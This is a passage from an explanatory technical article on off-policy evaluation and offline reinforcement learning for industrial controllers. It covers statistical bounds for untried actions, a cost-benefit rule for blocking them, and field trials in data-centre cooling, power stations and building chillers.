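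*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) argues that unobserved confounding is almost always a problem when the logging policy is unknown. Doctors, for example, rely on what they see and on conversations with patients, which hospital records often leave out. Small influences can also compound. If a hidden factor makes each weight wrong by 10%, the product of 20 weights can be wrong by a factor of almost seven.

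Engineers can run a sensitivity analysis by assuming a limit on the hidden influence and calculating the worst result within it. They then raise the limit until the new policy no longer looks better. Namkoong and colleagues got useful bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when the hidden factor persists over time, as a leaking inlet would.

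### No failures and no trials

For a single action, there is a simpler test. If an action has a failure probability of p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1−p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n = 100, p is about 3%, so after the tank's 100 drains at high without an overflow, the risk per drain is probably below 3%. In general, p is about 3/n, so showing that a risk is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

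If an action was never tried, the probability of seeing no failures is (1−p)^0 = 1 whatever its failure rate p, so the data can't rule out any rate, even 100%. Records of other actions don't help. In the tank's log, 999 of 1,000 decisions passed without an accident, but none of them was a fill at high.

This bound needs far fewer trials than the shield's Hoeffding margins do, but the trials must be independent and run under the conditions the new controller will face. A hundred readings from one long drain are correlated, so they are closer to one trial than to 100.

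### Why block by default?

Since the log doesn't show that an unseen action is dangerous, the case for blocking it rests on unequal costs. Let p be the chance of harm, C its cost and B the benefit forgone by blocking. An engineer should block the action when

p × C > B

The break-even risk is B/C. The following costs are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on them:

| Action | Benefit | Cost of harm | Break-even risk | Highest risk compatible with the log | Decision |
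|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill at high | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% | 100% | block |
| Drain at low | $200 | $50 | none | 100% | allow |
| Hold at high | $5 | $2,000 | 0.25% | about 25% | block |

The log has no records of draining at low or filling at high. Draining at low is worth trying even if it is certain to waste $50 of water. Filling at high is justified only if the risk of a flood is below one in 10,000, and showing that by trial would take about 30,000 fills without a flood, so the engineer should block it. The log does include holding at high, but its observed overflow rate of 5% is 20 times the break-even risk, so the engineer should block that too.

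Blocking also has the advantage that engineers can lift a block later but can't undo a flood. But a blocked action produces no new data, so a mistaken block can last indefinitely.

The rule can't be applied precisely to an unseen action, because p is unknown. Setting p to 1 would forbid every new action whose worst imaginable harm outweighs its benefit, which would include most useful changes to a plant. Engineers have to use what they know about the equipment to judge whether serious harm is plausible. If it is, and the benefit is small, they can justify blocking the action without a precise p.

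### When inaction is dangerous

So far, the only cost of blocking has been the lost benefit. If the fallback can also cause harm, with chance q and cost D, the engineer should block only when

p × C > B + q × D

Suppose the tank is 99% full and still filling, the drain is jammed, and the only other outlet is an emergency bypass that nobody has ever opened. Holding has a 90% chance of causing an overflow that costs $2,000, for an expected loss of $1,800. Opening the bypass might ruin a $1,000 pump. Opening it would be the better choice even if it were certain to ruin the pump, so a ban on unseen actions would increase the expected loss.

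In a similar example from medicine, Namkoong and colleagues compare two treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that differ only in whether they start with antibiotics. Both giving antibiotics unnecessarily and withholding them have risks. A controller that treated "no antibiotics" as automatically safe would make a medical decision without evaluating it. For states where every option is risky, engineers should rank the options in advance, including those that don't appear in the log.

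### When conditions change

Restricting a controller to logged actions protects it only while those actions still have the effects they had in the log. If the drain clogs, "drain at high" is still permitted, even though it no longer works as it did 100 times in the log. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* warns that some data become outdated as conditions change and may do harm if engineers keep using them.

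Dropping old records makes the bounds wider. If only ten of the 100 drains took place after a major repair, the upper limit on the risk rises from 3% to 26%. That may be too high for the usual rule to permit draining, even though it is probably still the safest choice. Engineers can retest the drain at a normal water level, where a failure does little damage, and monitor whether each drain lowers the water as fast as expected.

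### When the log is narrow

If the old controller drained at every high reading, blocking unseen actions forces the new controller to drain at high readings too. Off-policy evaluation also can't compare draining with any alternative at those readings. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as an extreme case of missing actions, because the logging policy doesn't choose actions at random. Its solution uses the randomness of people's clicks, which has no obvious equivalent in a tank.

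More records of the same behaviour can make a model worse. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) studies archived data from gas turbines. No single dataset contained enough information to build a full model, but several combined did. However, when all the data is joined into one very long record, the uninformative parts can outweigh the informative ones, so engineers should look for periods when something varied.

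Logs from other plants can also help. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other settings to evaluate actions that are completely new in the target setting. The settings must have enough in common for this to work. Records from Plant A would show that filling at high is harmless, but acting on that conclusion in Plant B would be disastrous.

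The remaining option is to vary the controller's actions deliberately, which makes it perform somewhat worse. Jiang and Xie note that companies often add a small amount of random choice to one-step decision systems so that they can evaluate other policies later. In the tank, this would be reasonable at the normal level, where all three actions have a good record, but including filling at the high level would be reckless. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) designs a data-gathering policy that reduces the variance of the evaluation while staying within a safety limit. The variation also has to suit the policy being tested. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if the logging policy collects only actions that the new policy would never take, the weighted estimate is zero.

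### What evidence would justify lifting a block?

The most useful evidence is often a fact about the equipment. Before allowing filling when the level is high, engineers need to know whether the inlet has a working cut-off valve. They can inspect the valve, then test it without risking a flood by shutting off the water supply, setting the gauge to read high and sending a fill command. Even if the valve closes in ten out of ten tests, its failure rate could be as high as 26%, so they may also want the manufacturer's reliability data or a second valve.

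If the danger increases gradually, a staged trial can help. The crew could start with small fills at 80%, with someone ready to close a manual valve, and measure how much each fill raises the water. They could then raise the starting level in small steps and stop well below the rim. This would justify permitting fills only up to the highest level tested, and only with the same flow rate and equipment. For a policy that makes many decisions in a row, the crew should test whole runs under supervision, since a few of these can be more informative than thousands of old traces.

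Engineers shouldn't lift the block on the basis of more records from the same operators, high replay scores, a low Good–Turing estimate, agreement among learned models or a certificate for the training data like Haroon and Fleming's, because none of these tests a fill at high. When engineers lift a block, they should record the conditions they tested and restore the block if the valve, pump or gauge changes.

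## How have controllers learned from logs performed on real plants?

A staged trial like the one suggested for the tank took place at a commercial data centre in China in 2024. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on old logs and let it run the cooling units in two server rooms. This controller's commands went straight to the equipment, whereas the water-treatment program recovered in *Trace2ST* only had to predict recorded commands. The operator first let the controller run four of the 10 or 11 units in each room, then six, and finally all of them.

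### Cooling a data centre

Each unit has a fan that blows cold air into the room and a valve that sets its supply of cold water. The old controllers were PIDs, simple feedback loops that react to the gap between a reading and its target. Their log has about 180,000 records from 20 months in Room A and about 140,000 from 15 months in Room B, taken at five-minute intervals.

The new policy π maximises the following quantity, averaged over the log, where a is the logged action:

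λ × Q(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − E(s,π(s))

The middle term keeps the policy close to the logged actions. E compares two learned models. One predicts how the room will change, and the other works backwards from the result. Their predicted changes should be equal and opposite, and E is large for actions where they aren't. Like disagreement within a group of networks, this check misses errors that both models share.

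This restriction is soft, because a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the distance from the log. Zhan and colleagues scale λ so that the first term averages between 2.5 and 10 in size, so a 10% rise in estimated value adds roughly 0.25 to 1. Running one fan 30 percentage points away from its logged speed subtracts at most 0.09. The temperature limit is also soft, because it is a reward penalty that grows as the air in front of the servers approaches 25°C.

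Before the trial, the researchers evaluated the policies on logged data and inspected their proposed actions without carrying them out. During the trial, the software averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. The paper describes no automatic fallback, but the PID controllers kept running the remaining units in the early stages.

The table shows how much less energy the cooling units used, relative to the servers' energy use.

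| Units under the new controller | Length of run | Saving, Room A | Saving, Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 to 7.5 hours | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 6 days | 16% | 16% |
| All | 1 day (A), 2.3 days (B) | 21% | 20% |

In Room B, the new controller also ran four units for 14 days in a row, and the PID controllers then ran them for another 14. The new controller used less energy at every server load. Zhan and colleagues saw no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of experiments.

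The savings cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. In Room A, these units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts, while the servers used over 550 kilowatts. The new controller ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly further, which could have shifted some of the work to the chillers and pumps outside. Any such shift was probably small, because the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable when the new controller took over, but the paper doesn't measure the energy use of the whole cooling system.

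The table also compares runs in September to November with PID control in May. Comparisons just before and after the autumn handover showed a clear drop too, so the saving is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Earlier claims about data-centre cooling had weaker support. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's reported 40% reduction in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

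Since violations were unacceptable in the data centre, Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a small testbed with 22 real servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. Conservative Q-learning saved energy but exceeded the temperature limit, so its pessimism about unlogged actions evidently didn't prevent violations. Zhan and colleagues' own method stayed within the limit.

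### Advising operators at coal-fired power stations

DeepThermal, an earlier system, advised human operators instead of controlling the plant directly. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *DeepThermal* that it was used at four coal-fired power stations in China. They used one to two years of logs from each generating unit, typically 1 to 2 million records, and left out older logs because the equipment had changed.

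They trained a simulator on the log, then trained the policy on both real and simulated steps. To limit untried actions, they slightly altered the input to each simulated step and discarded the step if the prediction changed too much. They also estimated how common similar state-action pairs were in the log, and reduced the reward r for rare ones:

reduced reward = r / (1 + κ × (l − p))

In the formula, p is the estimated density of the data, l is the density below which the formula reduces the reward, and κ sets the strength of the reduction. If κ × (l − p) is 1, the formula halves the reward.

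This works only because DeepThermal's rewards are always positive. In the tank, where the reward for a flood is −1, the same formula would change the reward for a predicted flood to −0.5, so a rarely tried action would look less dangerous. DeepThermal treats violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature as separate costs, but it doesn't raise those costs for rare pairs, so an action whose danger never appears in the log can still look safe.

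The operators saw the recommended settings next to the current ones and made any changes by hand, so they could reject bad advice. In tests lasting about one to two hours, combustion efficiency peaked 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. This comparison overstates the gain if efficiency fluctuates anyway. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% improvement would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year at a 600-megawatt unit. They report safe operation at all four stations, but don't say how often operators rejected the advice.

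### Buildings that gathered their own data

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google tested on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. This was the most carefully controlled of these trials, and it made the least use of an old log. For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, BCOOLER saved 9% at the university and 13% at the other site.

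The researchers ended up training BCOOLER only on data it had collected itself, although the old controller's log was about ten times as large. They retrained it every day. BCOOLER deliberately explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 per day in control, favouring actions that looked promising but had uncertain results. It chose the action it rated best in the other 95%, and even those decisions produced much more varied data than the old controller's fixed rules. The savings are therefore evidence for cautious learning during operation rather than for learning from an old log alone.

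BCOOLER's actions had to obey 59 fixed rules. Ten neural networks also predicted whether an action would break any of 24 limits on readings such as water temperature. BCOOLER discarded the action if the average prediction plus one standard deviation crossed a limit, even when it was exploring. If no action remained, or the plant exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount, the old controller took over automatically. The building's management system could also change an unsafe command before it reached the equipment.

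Violations still occurred at a rate similar to the old controller's. The researchers and building managers found some limits too tight and relaxed them during the trial.

### Why are routine logs so narrow?

The old controller's log was less useful to BCOOLER because a fixed program had made every decision. A model trained on that log could predict energy use with low average error from conditions such as the weather, without using the controller's actions, but it couldn't predict the effect of switching on another pump.

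The researchers found this problem by changing one action in a record, for instance from two chillers to one, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They tested a few dozen such relationships, and the combined result became their main criterion for deploying a new model. Engineers can run this kind of test on any learned model, but only for effects they already understand.

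The data centre's log was narrow too. Its operators rarely changed the temperature targets, and some fans ran at almost the same speed for long periods. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, explain that safety rules and routine control keep most data-centre logs this narrow, and propose using physics to fill the gaps. They build a digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep updating with measurements from the real plant. One way to train its models is to minimise

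error on the log + λ × violation of physical laws

Engineers can calculate the second part for any state and action, including those missing from the log. In the tank, water that flows in and doesn't flow out must raise the level. If the tank's base measures 2 square metres, a fill that adds 0.2 cubic metres raises the level by 10 centimetres. A model based on conservation of water predicts an overflow when such a fill starts 5 centimetres below the rim, even if nobody has tried it. But conservation of water doesn't determine whether a cut-off valve will stop the flow, so this model still can't distinguish Plant A from Plant B.

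Zhang and colleagues connect this idea to MOReL's bound, in which the possible loss grows with the model's largest error, α. They argue that physical constraints make α much smaller by ruling out most wrong models. That is plausible if the constraints describe the plant correctly, but a clogged drain or a valve missing from the drawings could still cause a large error.

After calibration on historical data, the twin's average errors for temperatures, cooling load and power were between 0.5% and 2.9%. The best controller trained in the twin used 4.09% less power than a rule-based one and always kept temperature and humidity within limits. These results come from the twin, not from the data centre. The calibration errors are also weak evidence of the twin's accuracy for unlogged actions, since the historical data came from routine operation.

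Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar remedy. Meta trains the policy on both historical sensor data and simulated conditions that its data centres haven't yet experienced.

### Methods tested in case studies and simulation

Logs of start-ups and grade changes, in which a plant switches from one product to another, are often more varied. Operators usually manage these transitions by hand, and many of the most experienced are retiring. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, learn two things from logs of past transitions: an estimate Q of each action's long-term reward, and a model of which state-action pairs resemble the logged ones. At each step, a solver then looks for the action that maximises

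Q(s,a) − w₁ × (distance from the logged data) − w₂ × (rate of change of the controls)

Keeping these terms separate lets engineers adjust the controller's caution through the weights w₁ and w₂. The distance term is a penalty like those described earlier, not a ban. The last term reduces wear on the equipment but could slow an emergency response.

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON in two case studies, the start-up of a polymer reactor and a grade change on a paper machine. In both, it scored higher on average than the best transition in the log, and it beat implicit Q-learning. HOFLON can apparently combine good parts of different runs, but a high total reward doesn't show how close the process came to a dangerous state.

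Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, add a correction after the policy has chosen an action. A neural network learns a cost C(s,a), and the software moves the action in the direction that lowers this cost:

a ← a − η × (slope of C with respect to a)

Suppose the policy proposes opening a valve to 60%, and the cost of opening it to a% is (a − 40)². The slope at 60 is 40, so with a step size η of 0.25 the first correction lowers the opening to 50% and the next lowers it to 45%. The network's design makes the cost C convex in the action, so it has no separate dips where the correction could get stuck.

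Convexity also limits what the cost can represent. The pump described earlier runs well at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute but might shake itself apart at 2,000. A convex cost that is low at both safe speeds must also be low at 2,000, so the correction could move the pump towards the dangerous speed.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated polymer reactor, using logs from simple feedback controllers with random settings. Without the correction, the learned policies tended to settle slightly away from the target. With it, they could outperform conventional control and remained stable during start-up and both kinds of grade change. The random settings probably made these logs more varied than those of a plant that has kept the same settings for years. The researchers didn't train the cost to meet the mathematical conditions that would guarantee stability.

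### When a good simulation result fails on the plant

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller for the heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Germany. The network has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator, not from a log, so its results aren't evidence for or against offline learning, but they do show how much can change between a simulator and a real plant. In this table, the shortfall is how far the supply temperature fell below its target.

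| Test | Cost, rule-based (cents/kWh) | Cost, learned (cents/kWh) | Shortfall, rule-based | Shortfall, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 90 days | 8.8 | 7.2 | 1.1°C | 0.9°C |
| Real plant, 3 days | 8.3 | 8.6 | 1.1°C | 3.5°C |

The learned controller was 18% cheaper in simulation but about 4% more expensive on the plant, where it also supplied heat less reliably. The simulator had seemed accurate, with two-day totals for electricity and gas within 6% and 5% of the measured values. The runs on the plant were short and started from different conditions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

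In both tests, the learned controller kept switching the storage between charging and discharging and never used one of the heat and power units. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the reward weights and too little emphasis on later rewards. A controller learned from a log could have the same problems.

Other difficulties would carry over. Each storage tank has only three temperature sensors, so the controller can't tell exactly how much heat is left. Equipment wears out and energy tariffs change, which may require retraining. Operators may also distrust a controller that behaves very differently from the one they know. Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline learning next, partly because accurate simulators take so much work to build.

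### Did the trials test safety?

The data-centre trial is good evidence that a controller learned from a log can save energy under ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about rare failures. If its 2,000 hours were independent tests, a record without violations would still be compatible with a rate of 0.15% per hour, or about 13 violations a year. The main runs with every unit under the new controller totalled only 79 hours, and no violations in that time would be compatible with a rate of almost 4% per hour. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring hours are similar.

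The PID controllers also stayed below 25°C throughout their 14-day run, so the trial couldn't show that the new controller was safer. The new controller adapted well in one of the harder tests, a sharp drop and rise in the load of one server rack. The paper reports no test with a broken fan or a faulty sensor.

Existing protections make the results harder to interpret. Operators could ignore DeepThermal's advice, and the old controller could take over from BCOOLER at any time. At the ETA Research Factory, the rule-based controller took over whenever the storage temperature left its limits and kept control until the temperature recovered. Engineers should keep such protections, but a safe result then shows only that the learned controller and its protections were safe together. Judging the learned controller alone would require knowing how often it was overridden, which none of these studies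 reports.

These protections also had time to work because the temperature of a building or a server room usually changes over minutes. A fallback that takes over after a limit is crossed would come too late for a fill at high in Plant B.

No trial on a working plant compared the same controller with and without its restriction on untried actions, so the trials can't show whether the restriction prevented any accidents. The data-centre researchers came closest by removing the time-reversal check on their testbed, which made the controller less energy-efficient.
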